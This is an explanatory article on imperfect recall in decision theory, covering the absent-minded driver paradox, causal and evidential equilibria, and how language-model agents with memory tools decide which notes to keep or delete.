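# Imperfect recall and agents that choose what to forget

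## What does it mean for an agent to choose what it forgets?

In decision theory and game theory, an agent has imperfect recall when it faces a decision without information it held earlier. The mathematician Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but game theorists mostly left imperfect recall out of their models after that. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) returned to it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, which studies problems with a single decision maker. Many later papers build on their definitions.

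Designers often have reasons to build AI systems that forget, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker used simplified models of the game that dropped unimportant details of past play so that they could represent the current situation in more detail. A driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store information about the driver. In both cases the designer decides in advance what the system will forget, but an agent built on a language model can decide some of this itself while it works.

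An agent might spend many hours moving a company's records from an old database to a new one. The model works from the text in its context window, which has a fixed size and steadily fills with file listings, error messages and the model's own reasoning. Trimming this text can help even before the window is full, because models may retrieve information less precisely from longer contexts, according to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. So the agent has to decide what to write to a store outside the window, what to summarize and what to delete. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes commands that let Claude create, edit, rename and delete notes in a directory that persists between sessions. In an accompanying instruction, Anthropic warns Claude that its context might be reset at any moment and that it may lose anything it has not recorded. Yu, Yao and colleagues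 (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, train a model to choose among six memory operations.

Some of the forgetting in such systems is outside the agent's control. Developers can switch on context editing, which clears old tool results as the context window nears its limit, or compaction, which replaces the whole conversation with a summary. Both run automatically. But when the model issues a command to delete a note, it chooses to forget, because it could have kept the note.

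### Decision problems and information sets

Piccione and Rubinstein define a decision problem by five parts: a set of histories, each a sequence of moves by the agent or by chance; a utility for every complete history; a list of the histories after which chance moves; the probabilities of those moves; and a grouping of the agent's decision points into information sets. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. The same actions must be available at every point in the group, and the agent must follow the same rule at all of them.

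A simple version of the database job has two steps. The old database writes its dates in format A or format B, with equal probability. In step one, the agent reads the format in its notes and, while tidying them, either keeps that line or deletes it. Its context then resets. In step two, it writes a conversion script for A or for B, and it gets a utility of 1 if the script fits the format and 0 otherwise.

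The agent's experience at a history *h*, written exp(*h*), is the ordered list of the information sets it has passed through and the actions it has taken there. The agent has perfect recall if exp(*h*) = exp(*h′*) whenever *h* and *h′* lie in the same information set. This means that at every decision it knows everything it has observed and done. If the agent keeps the line, at step two it is in one of two separate information sets, one for each format. If it deletes the line, the histories "A, then delete" and "B, then delete" fall into a single information set. The agent saw A in one and B in the other, so its experience differs between them and its recall is imperfect.

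Ignorance alone does not make an agent's recall imperfect. If the agent had never looked up the format, it would be just as uncertain at step two, but it would have forgotten nothing.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) draws on a result that splits perfect recall into three independent requirements: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and "before" and "after" keep an unambiguous meaning for it. An agent that fails either of the first two is forgetful, meaning it has lost an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier choice. The deleted date format is an example of a lost observation. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate a lost choice with a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks left or right before the whistle, forgets that pick, and picks again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if the two picks agree.

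Absent-mindedness breaks the third requirement. An absent-minded agent cannot tell whether it has already faced its current decision, so one information set contains both a history and a later continuation of it. Suppose an agent must pay an invoice once and then close the file. It earns 1 for doing so, and 0 if it pays twice or closes the file without paying. If its context resets after the payment and no log survives, it cannot tell whether it has already paid. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) studies an abstract game tree of exactly this shape. The best-known case is Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

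A step counter removes the difficulty. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes throughout that players know how many actions they have played, which rules out absent-mindedness because any two points on the same path have different counts. If the invoice agent's notes include the step number, it pays at step one, closes at step two and earns 1.

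### Plans and two ways to randomise

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. A plan is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected utility as judged before anything happens. In the database job, if keeping notes doesn't reduce utility, one such plan is to keep the line and write the script that matches it, which gives a utility of 1.

An agent may also randomise, and with imperfect recall the timing matters. Under a mixed strategy, the agent draws a complete pure strategy once, at the start, and follows it to the end. Under a behavioural strategy, it has a probability for each action at each information set and draws again each time it reaches that set. A language model that samples its output anew on each run, with no record of earlier draws, is close to using a behavioural strategy.

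Mixed and behavioural strategies can give different results in the shoot-out. A mixed strategy can choose "left, left" half of the time and "right, right" the other half, so the two picks always agree. If a behavioural strategy gives each side a probability of one half at each pick, the picks agree only half of the time. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the mixed strategy implicitly relies on a form of memory, since something has to carry the first draw over to the second pick. They therefore work with behavioural strategies.

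With the unlogged invoice, by contrast, a behavioural strategy can beat every mixed one. "Always pay" pays twice and "always close" leaves the bill unpaid, so both pure strategies earn 0, and so does any mixture of them. If the agent instead pays with probability *x* at every visit, the probability that it pays exactly once and then closes is *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest, at 1/4, when *x* = 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general pattern, part of which goes back to the mathematician John Isbell in 1957. Some pure strategy always does at least as well as any behavioural one if there is no absent-mindedness, but wherever there is absent-mindedness, some payoffs make a behavioural strategy strictly better than every pure strategy.

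### How a memory operation redraws the information sets

When an agent edits its notes, it chooses which situations it will be able to tell apart later. Suppose *m*(*h*) is the text in front of the agent when it next decides after history *h*. If the model is unchanged, the decision points after *h* and *h′* belong to the same information set when *m*(*h*) = *m*(*h′*). Deleting a line or summarising a page replaces *m*(*h*) with *f*(*m*(*h*)), where *f* is the edit. Texts that were identical before the edit stay identical, and some that differed may become identical. An edit can therefore merge situations but never separate them. To separate them again, the agent needs a fresh observation, such as a second look at the old database.

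Schlegel and Sun build a formal model on the same idea, in which a player may take a pill during a game. Taking it makes the player's later information sets coarser, and not taking it changes nothing. In their first example, one player chooses A or B, and the second player can take the pill before replying and forget which it was. The pill corresponds to the delete command, except that the player always remembers taking it, while a deleted file may leave no trace. An agent that finds no line about date formats may be unable to tell whether it deleted one or never had one.

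The agent may not consider that the formats could differ. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) treats such loss of awareness as an extreme form of forgetting, in which the player does not realise that she has forgotten anything. The standard theory cannot represent this because it assumes that a player who does not know where she is in the game tree still knows the whole tree.

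An agent that knows its own plan can also make up for a missing note. Suppose that keeping the line about the date format lowers the payoff by a small amount *c*. Always keeping it yields 1 − *c*, and always deleting it yields 1/2. But the agent can also keep the line if the format is A and delete it if the format is B. If the line is missing, the agent can then infer that the format is B, so it always writes the right script. It loses *c* only half of the time, so this plan yields 1 − *c*/2, which is better than both other plans for any *c* between 0 and 1. The information set after deletion still contains an A history and a B history, but the agent can rule out the A history because it knows its own rule.

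This plan works only if the agent at step two remembers the rule and nothing else removes notes. Piccione and Rubinstein say their framework is not equipped to handle partial recall of one's own strategy. The *Memory tool* page advises developers to delete files that have gone unread for a long time, and after such a deletion a missing line no longer indicates B.

### The assumption that Piccione and Rubinstein set aside

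Piccione and Rubinstein write that in practice "a decision maker can affect what he remembers", but they assume that he may not use any external device to keep track of what he would otherwise lose. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the trade-off between more memory and the cost of memory. The restriction was sensible for their purpose, which was to work out how to interpret a given set of information sets. But a notes directory is an external device, so for an agent that has one, the restriction rules out the choice of what to forget.

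One fix is to include the memory operation in the problem as an ordinary action, like "keep" and "delete" in the database example. The larger problem has fixed information sets again, and all the definitions apply to it. But the agent can now enter or avoid the branches with imperfect recall, so its plan has to cover what it will store as well as what it will do. Influence diagrams with limited memory can represent such problems more compactly.

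A further weakness of the classical formalism is that an information set records what a player can distinguish, but not whether missing information never arrived or arrived and was lost. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, trace this weakness to Kuhn's gloss on perfect recall, which refers to what the rules of the game allow a player to remember. They object that memory belongs to the player, and that it is unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering. They describe the flow of messages to the player separately from the player's ability to retain them, and prove that every standard pattern of information sets can arise from some combination of the two. A developer can often observe the two separately in a language-model agent, by logging what entered the context and comparing it with what the agent stored.

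Others have since let the agent choose what to forget. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) model agents whose utility falls as they use more computation, and note that such an agent "can rationally choose to forget".

### Deleted text, unreachable text and changed weights

People who work with language models use "forgetting" for three events, which the notation of Yu and colleagues helps distinguish. At each step, their agent has a context *C*, a long-term store *M* and the model's parameters θ, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

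When the agent deletes an entry from *M*, it loses access to the text, but the developer may still have a backup. Claude only requests the deletion, and the developer's application carries it out on storage that the developer controls.

An agent loses access to text when the text still exists but is not in its context when it decides. The agent may never open a stored file, or it may see only part of one. The view command in Anthropic's tool, for example, cuts off text files longer than 16,000 characters unless the model asks for further lines. Lost access and deletion can produce the same information set at the moment of decision, but the agent can later open a file that still exists. In a related failure, the text is in the context but the model does not use it. Piccione and Rubinstein allow for this too. Their driver may have a perfect picture of every exit in his mind and still fail to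 recognise the seventeenth because he cannot draw the inference.

Unlearning, which removes knowledge from the model's weights, changes θ and so alters how the model responds to every text it reads. Deletion and lost access change which text it reads. In the terms of the theory, unlearning replaces the decision maker, while deletion and lost access change the information sets of the same decision maker. Imperfect recall, as used here, covers only deletion and lost access.

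### Isbell's team

Isbell also proposed an interpretation of imperfect recall that involves no memory loss. As Piccione and Rubinstein report it, the decision maker is an organisation whose many members share the same interests and act at different times, following instructions given in advance. The organisation "forgets" because it has to keep the instructions simple or because its members communicate poorly. In bridge, for example, North and South win or lose together but can't see each other's cards, and Gimbert and colleagues model the pair as one player with imperfect recall. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) likewise treats two team-mates, who each choose a side of a coin without consulting the other, as a single player.

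This reading suits an agent that runs as a series of sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares such an agent to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. The sessions can share weights and standing instructions, but what one learns reaches the next only through the files it leaves. No single session has to forget anything. A deleted note is then a message that one member of the team decided not to send, and the ex ante optimal plan is the set of instructions that serves the team best. Absent-mindedness corresponds to two members receiving identical briefings and being unable to tell which of them is acting first.

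The comparison is weakest on shared aims. The members of Isbell's organisation have the same fixed interests and differ only in what they know. In the pattern Anthropic recommends for long software projects, the first session writes a checklist that defines the scope of the work, and every later session reads it before starting. Later sessions therefore get some of their goals from the same files as their knowledge, and a session that edits those files can change both.

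## What should the absent-minded driver do?

Two sessions of an agent that start from identical notes are in much the same position as Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who sits in a bar planning his trip home along a motorway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, for a payoff of 1. He knows before he leaves that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second.

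A driver who could count the exits would earn 4. The absent-minded driver needs one rule that serves at both.

### Planning at the bar

If the driver cannot randomise, he has two plans. Exiting at every opportunity earns 0 and never exiting earns 1, so at the bar he decides never to exit. This plan takes him past both exits on every trip, so when he reaches one, he concludes that he is equally likely to be at either. Turning off now would earn 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2, which is more than the 1 he would get by continuing. He therefore wants to change his plan and turn off. But a driver who plans to turn off at every exit never gets past the first. If that is his plan, he must be at the first exit, where turning off earns 0, and he wants to continue after all.

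Economists usually attribute such reversals to a change in tastes or to new information about chance events. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that neither occurs here, since the driver's preferences stay the same and he was certain from the outset that he would reach an exit.

Randomising gives him a better plan. Let *p* be the probability that he continues, with a fresh draw at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

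*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of *V* is 4 − 6*p*, so *V* is highest at *p* = 2/3. This is his ex ante optimal plan, with an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would yield 1.25.

### Reconsidering at an exit

Under this plan, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, the first exit makes up 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all the exits he meets. If he bases his belief on this frequency, he assigns probability α = 0.6 to being at the first exit.

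He now asks which *p* would be best from here on. If he is at the first exit, the new *p* will govern both exits and earn him *V*(*p*). If he is at the second, it will govern only that one and earn him 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 0.6 this gives *p* = 1/3, so he wants to continue half as often as he planned. By his own calculation, the switch raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits earns only *V*(1/3) = 1 per trip, no more than if he had always driven on to the motel. The formula returns the original 2/3 only if α = 1, which would mean that he is sure he hasn't passed an exit yet. Piccione and Rubinstein call that belief unreasonable.

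The new rule is also inconsistent with the belief it was based on, because a driver who continues less often is less often at the second exit. To find a rule the driver would not want to change, we can require that α match the rule, so that α = 1/(1 + *p*). Substituting this into the formula gives *p* = (4 − 3*p*)/6, so *p* = 4/9. The driver exits with probability 5/9 and earns *V*(4/9) = 32/27, or about 1.19. This is the only time-consistent plan under Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, and it is worse than the ex ante optimum, which is not time consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 reply to a journal symposium on the problem, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, once gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but by the algebra it is the probability of exiting.

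### Beliefs about which exit this is

The driver's expected payoff rises when he reaches an exit, even if he keeps the same plan. The plan was worth 4/3 at the bar, but at an exit he values it at 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. Grove and Halpern pointed out in the symposium that he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, although the same offer seemed fair at the bar.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain how this can happen without new information. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the motorway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which he cannot tell apart. At the start, he gives a probability of 1/4 to the car passing both. At an exit he raises this to 1/3, because he may already be at the second. Suppose someone offers him a $30 ticket, at the start and again at each exit, that pays $100 if the car passes both. Buying one at the start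 would lose him $5 on average, but buying one at every exit would earn him $5 per trip on average, because he buys two tickets on every winning trip. The probability of 1/3 is right for bets that recur at every exit, and 1/4 is right for bets he makes once per trip. A similar shift occurs in their second example, which involves forgetfulness but no absent-mindedness.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way of forming beliefs. Each possible trip keeps the probability it had at the bar, and the driver divides that probability equally among the exits he meets on the trip. With *p* = 2/3, a third of trips end at the first exit. The other two thirds reach both exits, so half of their probability goes to the first, which gives α = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The driver still wants to revise his plan, this time to *p* = 5/12.

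The same two rules give different answers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. If she counts wakings, she gives a probability of 1/3 to the outcome with a single waking, which philosophers call thirding. If she keeps the coin's original odds, she gives it 1/2, which they call halving. The driver's α = 0.6 comes from thirding.

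Halving can lose the driver money, as Piccione and Rubinstein show in another example. A coin toss sends the driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, and he always continues. At every exit, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the one-exit road and loses $1 otherwise. A halver gives each road a probability of 1/2, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts every time. Over the whole trip, he wins $1.10 on the one-exit road or loses $2 on the two-exit road, for an average loss of 45 cents. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view on which rule is right.

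One can also deny that the driver should use such a probability when he decides. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. "I am at the second exit" violates this condition, because it depends on what the driver did at the first. A comment on Wei Dai's post *the absent minded driver*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that "I am at the first exit and not the second" is not a well-defined event for the trip as a whole, because on a trip that passes both exits it is true at one moment and false at another. On this view, the driver can say only that he is at one exit or the other, which he knew would happen, so he has nothing to update on and keeps maximising *V*(*p*). Another commenter finds this approach unsatisfying because it leaves the driver with no answer to an ordinary question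 about where he is.

### A driver who controls only the present exit

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) let the driver have a belief about his location but still deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, not what to do at the other. The same reasoning applies at both exits, and he knows this. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask whether his present action is the best reply to it.

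Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit and assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he exits now, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he earns 1. Continuing therefore also has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

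This balance occurs only at the optimum. For any *p*, if his beliefs match it, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). The numerator is the slope of *V*, and the denominator is the average number of exits he meets per trip. So deviating from the plan at a single exit looks attractive exactly when a small change to the whole plan in the same direction would raise the plan's value at the bar.

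Piccione and Rubinstein already made this calculation in their original paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They call it the modified multiself approach because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self. They also prove that every ex ante optimal behavioural strategy passes the test in any decision problem of this kind.

The result depends on thirding and on the driver being able to randomise. A halver with α = 2/3 values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would abandon the plan. Wei Dai observes that no rule passes if the driver cannot randomise. A driver who always continues would rather exit, and one who always exits would rather continue once and take the second exit.

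### Other arguments for the same plan

Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that a well-formulated decision problem never places two points of the same path in one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Each is equally likely to act first, doesn't know whether the other has already acted, and takes the other's behaviour as given. If the other agent continues with probability *q*, exiting is worth 2*q* and continuing is worth 2 − *q*. These are equal when *q* = 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is the driver's optimal plan. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) formalises this reading with a model in which the agents have perfect recall but imperfect information.

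But the two-agent game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half of the time the continuing agent comes first and they get home, so this equilibrium is worth 2, while no plan for the original driver earns more than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that Gilboa has changed the problem, and they doubt that anyone would think of the driver as two selves with an equal chance of acting first. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, tried to reconcile several of the arguments. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) write in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that he showed Gilboa agrees with Aumann and colleagues in substance, though not in form.

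Joseph Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders his plan only the first time he reaches an information set. Any change then happens at the first exit, so α = 1 and the formula for the revised plan gives 2/3. As a possible defence, Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver might treat his wish to change the plan as a sign that he is at the first exit, since he would have acted on the wish at the first opportunity. But they object that a driver who draws conclusions from wishing to change the plan should also draw conclusions from not wishing to.

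In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) questions whether an agent can change its behaviour at a later point where it will see no sign that the plan has changed. There, it will assume it has followed the original plan and act accordingly. Battigalli therefore lets the agent revise only its present action and its behaviour at information sets that the original plan would never reach, since arriving at one would reveal a change of plan. The optimal plan reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so arriving there reveals no change, and the driver can revise only what he does now.

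Piccione and Rubinstein answer with a military example. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion he drew from it. This is a good reply for many kinds of forgetting, but it doesn't help the driver much. If he could carry a changed instruction from the first exit to the second, he could infer from the change that he had already passed an exit. He would then no longer be absent-minded and could get home every time.

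### Could his choice cover more than one exit?

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the paradox disappears under each set of assumptions, but deny that any set is compulsory. Aumann and colleagues had written that only a mysterious psychic process could let a driver set his behaviour at a later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what process persuades the driver that changing his action now tells him nothing about what he will do at the next exit, where he will face identical circumstances. Lipman describes a driver who assumes that the strategy he picks will apply now and at every later exit, and who ends up exiting with probability 5/9.

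They agree on which plan to make at the bar, but not on whether an agent that maximises expected payoff at each exit will carry it out. For the choice at the bar, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimum "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Piccione and Rubinstein also agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that the right approach will stay mysterious until theorists have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players. Lambert and colleagues side with Aumann and his co-authors for cases where a player can reconsider a plan at any time but cannot commit to the new one, and recommend other methods when the player has more control over the future.

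The argument for 5/9 has its own weakness. Lipman's driver expects to follow his new rule at later exits, but he estimates where he is by assuming that he followed the old rule at any earlier one. If identical circumstances will lead him to the same choice at the next exit, they should also have led him to it at the previous one. A consistent driver would assume that his present choice applies either at every exit he reaches or only at the current one.

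### Causal and evidential decision theory

Later writers describe these two options using two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Turning off here doesn't cause the driver to turn off anywhere else, so he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, he also considers what his action is evidence of. Deciding to turn off here is evidence that he does the same whenever he reaches an exit, before or after this one.

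Each decision theory must be paired with a suitable rule for forming beliefs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) matches causal decision theory with a general form of thirding, and evidential decision theory with a form of halving called generalized double halving. Under double halving, the driver still gives each complete trip the probability it had at the bar. Every trip reaches an exit, so when he evaluates a rule evidentially, he gets *V*(*p*) again and chooses 2/3.

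The driver goes wrong if he combines evidential decision theory with thirding. He then maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which peaks at about 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's post derived this figure and traced the error to double counting. A trip that passes both exits contains two instances of the decision but has only one payoff, which the formula counts twice.

| What the driver thinks his choice settles | Belief rule | Probability of continuing | Value at the bar |
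|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only (causal) | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This exit and any later one | Thirding | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Every exit, earlier or later (evidential) | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Every exit, earlier or later (evidential) | Double halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Bets give another reason for the pairing. Tewolde and colleagues point to work by Piccione and Rubinstein, by Briggs (2010), and by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) on which combinations protect an agent from a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The problem already appears with the single bet on the coin-chosen roads, where the halver lost money because he judged each bet alone, as a causal reasoner does. An evidential halver assumes that if he accepts one bet he accepts them all, so he sees an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2 and refuses. But an evidential thirder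 can lose money on a different bet, one that wins $1 at each exit of the two-exit road and loses $3 on the one-exit road. He gives the two-exit road a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice there, so he accepts, although the policy loses 50 cents per trip on average. A causal thirder counts only one win at a time and refuses.

### Why an equilibrium can be worse than the plan

Each theory defines its own kind of equilibrium, a strategy that the agent has no reason to leave at any information set it reaches. In a causal equilibrium, the agent cannot gain by departing from the strategy once and following it everywhere else. In an evidential equilibrium, it cannot gain by changing how it acts at every visit to one information set while keeping the rest of the strategy the same. Tewolde and colleagues measure both kinds of gain as changes in expected utility, calculated at the outset.

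Every ex ante optimum is an evidential equilibrium, because changing the rule for an information set produces another strategy the agent could have chosen at the start, and no such strategy beats the optimum. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. As with the driver, the gain from a one-time departure measures how fast expected utility would rise if the agent moved its rule slightly towards the new action at every visit. If this gain were positive, a small enough change to the rule would raise expected utility, so the strategy would not be an evidential equilibrium. Without absent-mindedness, the agent visits each information set at most once, so the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

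Neither implication holds in reverse. In Tewolde and colleagues' longer version of the driver's problem, the driver earns 6 if he continues twice and exits at the third opportunity, and nothing otherwise. A driver who always exits earns 0. If he continued once, he would exit at the next opportunity and still earn 0, so his rule is a causal equilibrium. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because randomising at every exit would give him a chance of earning 6. The best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which earns 8/9 on average.

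A causal equilibrium can even be the worst rule available. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman who waits either at the first exit or at the end of the motorway, and a camera that catches anyone who takes the second exit. The driver earns 1 if she escapes and 0 if she doesn't. If the policeman is equally likely to be in either place and the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, she escapes with probability ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p*². Always exiting and always continuing each succeed half of the time, whereas tossing a coin at every exit succeeds only 37.5% of the time, less than any other rule. Yet if she is tossing coins, exiting and continuing each give her a 1/3 chance of escape as judged at an exit, so no single departure helps. She is indifferent because the slope of the escape probability is zero at its minimum, just as it would be at an interior maximum.

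Evidential equilibria can also be suboptimal, because the agent considers one information set at a time. Another example from Tewolde and colleagues uses the forgotten choice from the penalty shoot-out but changes the payoffs. Going right twice earns 2, going left twice earns 1, and a mismatch earns less than either. An agent that expects to go left at one step does best to go left at the other, so "left, left" is an equilibrium under both theories. It remains one however high the payoff for "right, right" is raised, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

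Causal equilibria are easier to find than ex ante optimal strategies. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes them as well suited to optimisation algorithms. To check whether a strategy is a causal equilibrium, one only has to compare the pure actions at each information set. Deciding whether any strategy reaches a target value is NP-complete, even when a small error is allowed, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A designer who cannot compute the ex ante optimum may have to settle for a causal equilibrium. In some models, equilibrium plans are also ex ante optimal. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a forgetful respondent who faces a series of offers, and the equilibria are exactly those in which the respondent's plan is ex ante optimal against the offers.

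An agent that can compute the optimal plan may not need to reason about equilibria. Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember the plan he made at the bar, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. Updateless decision theory gives essentially this advice. The agent chooses the best policy as judged from the start and doesn't revise it based on where it now seems to be. This seems right for the driver, because it gives the best payoff whether or not he can randomise, and he doesn't have to settle how likely he is to be at the first exit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* reaches a compatible verdict by a different argument. It finds that his evaluation of the plan changes on the road, but that the danger of his abandoning it is only apparent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) continues work on whether a causal reasoner could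 justify the same policy with different beliefs about its location.

All these results assume that information sets never overlap, so if a driver at one exit thinks he might be at the other, the reverse is also true. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognise the first exit but could not tell at the second which one he had reached. Their framework cannot represent him. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption and gives a case where an ex ante optimal plan fails the test of Aumann and colleagues. He also shows that in such problems an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

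## Why can forgetting make an agent abandon its own plan?

The driver wants to change his plan because he cannot tell one exit from the next. An agent that always knows which step it has reached can also want to abandon its best plan if it is about to forget something it has learned.

Economists trace such reversals to changing tastes, and also to plans that work by influencing other people. Once those people have acted on the plan, the planner would gain by doing something else. *Time consistent institutional design* recounts how Kydland and Prescott formalised the inconsistency of optimal policy in 1977. The second example in Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper involves neither cause, because it has only one agent, whose preferences stay the same throughout.

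### A coin the agent will forget

An agent sees a fair coin land heads or tails. It can stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets how the coin landed and must then say which side came up. A correct answer earns 3 if the coin landed heads and 4 if it landed tails. A wrong answer loses 6 after heads and 2 after tails. The payoffs come from the match-nature game in Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (2022).

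| Plan | Payoff after heads | Payoff after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop after heads; continue after tails and say "tails" | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Continue after heads and say "heads"; stop after tails | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always continue and say "heads" | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Always continue and say "tails" | −6 | 4 | −1 |

The best plan is to stop after heads, and to continue after tails and say "tails". Under this plan, the agent has to name a side only after tails, so if it is still playing, it can work out that the coin landed tails.

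Suppose the coin lands heads. Under the plan, the agent stops and takes 2, but it would earn 3 by continuing and saying "heads". The agent therefore wants to switch, so the plan is not time consistent.

The plan cannot make the last choice depend on how the coin landed, because the agent will have forgotten the result by then. With perfect recall, the plan could specify what to do after heads at every later step, so an agent with the best plan would have no reason to abandon it on learning that the coin landed heads.

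No other plan is time consistent either. The agent could earn at most 3 after seeing heads and at most 4 after seeing tails. A time-consistent plan would have to earn both amounts, but the agent can't say both "heads" and "tails" at the same information set.

The agent in the database job faces a similar temptation. Its best plan was to keep the note if the format was A and delete it if the format was B, so that a missing note would mean B. After reading A, it could avoid the small burden of keeping the note by deleting it too, provided it later wrote the script for A. But if it still follows the original plan at step two, it will take the missing note to mean B and write the wrong script.

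### What the later self has to know

Switching after heads helps only if the agent knows about the switch when it names a side. Otherwise it follows the original plan, says "tails" and loses 6. If it acts on the change with probability *q*, continuing is worth 3*q* − 6(1 − *q*), or 9*q* − 6, which exceeds the certain 2 from stopping only if *q* is above 8/9. An agent that always continues after heads, but never lets its later self know of the change, averages −1, compared with 3 if it keeps to its plan.

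Battigalli uses a variant of this problem to illustrate his objection to unobserved changes of plan. He holds that having a plan includes trusting that one has kept to it. The difficulty is clearer still if two teammates share the payoff and the second names the side the coin landed on. If the first continues after heads, the second will take this as a signal that the coin landed tails. Battigalli accepts that an agent might have some way of changing its later beliefs, but then the model should include it, which would make it a different decision problem.

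In their reply to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein list questions that the standard model leaves open, including when the agent makes its decisions and whether it can change its strategy partway through. The answers don't affect optimal behaviour if the agent has perfect recall, but in the coin problem they determine whether the agent should switch.

A modeller has to specify whether the agent remembers its strategy. With the payoffs above, an agent that forgot its plan could work it out again, because only one plan is best. Halpern and Pass then change the payoffs after tails to match those after heads, so that naming the right side earns 3 and naming the wrong side loses 6 in both cases. Two plans then tie for best, each worth 2.5. The agent can continue only after tails and say "tails", or continue only after heads and say "heads". If it doesn't remember which plan it chose, it has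 no basis for naming either side. A random guess would lose 1.5 on average, so Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might always stop. A fixed rule for breaking ties would also solve the problem, but a language model that reasons afresh each time may break the same tie differently.

The model also needs a rule for when the agent may plan. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that an agent can make a better last choice if it can wait to decide until it has seen the coin. After heads, it would adopt the plan "continue and say heads", and after tails, "continue and say tails". It would average 3.5, as much as with perfect recall. But this works only if the agent still has the new plan when it names a side, so the model also needs a rule for whether the agent can record a change of plan.

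### Storing a conclusion instead of the facts

Piccione and Rubinstein note that this example could be told as their story of an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position but can send the order to fire. In this version, the officer in the field sees the coin and the artillery officer has to name the side. The message "say heads" is enough to earn 3 after heads, even if the artillery officer never learns anything about a coin.

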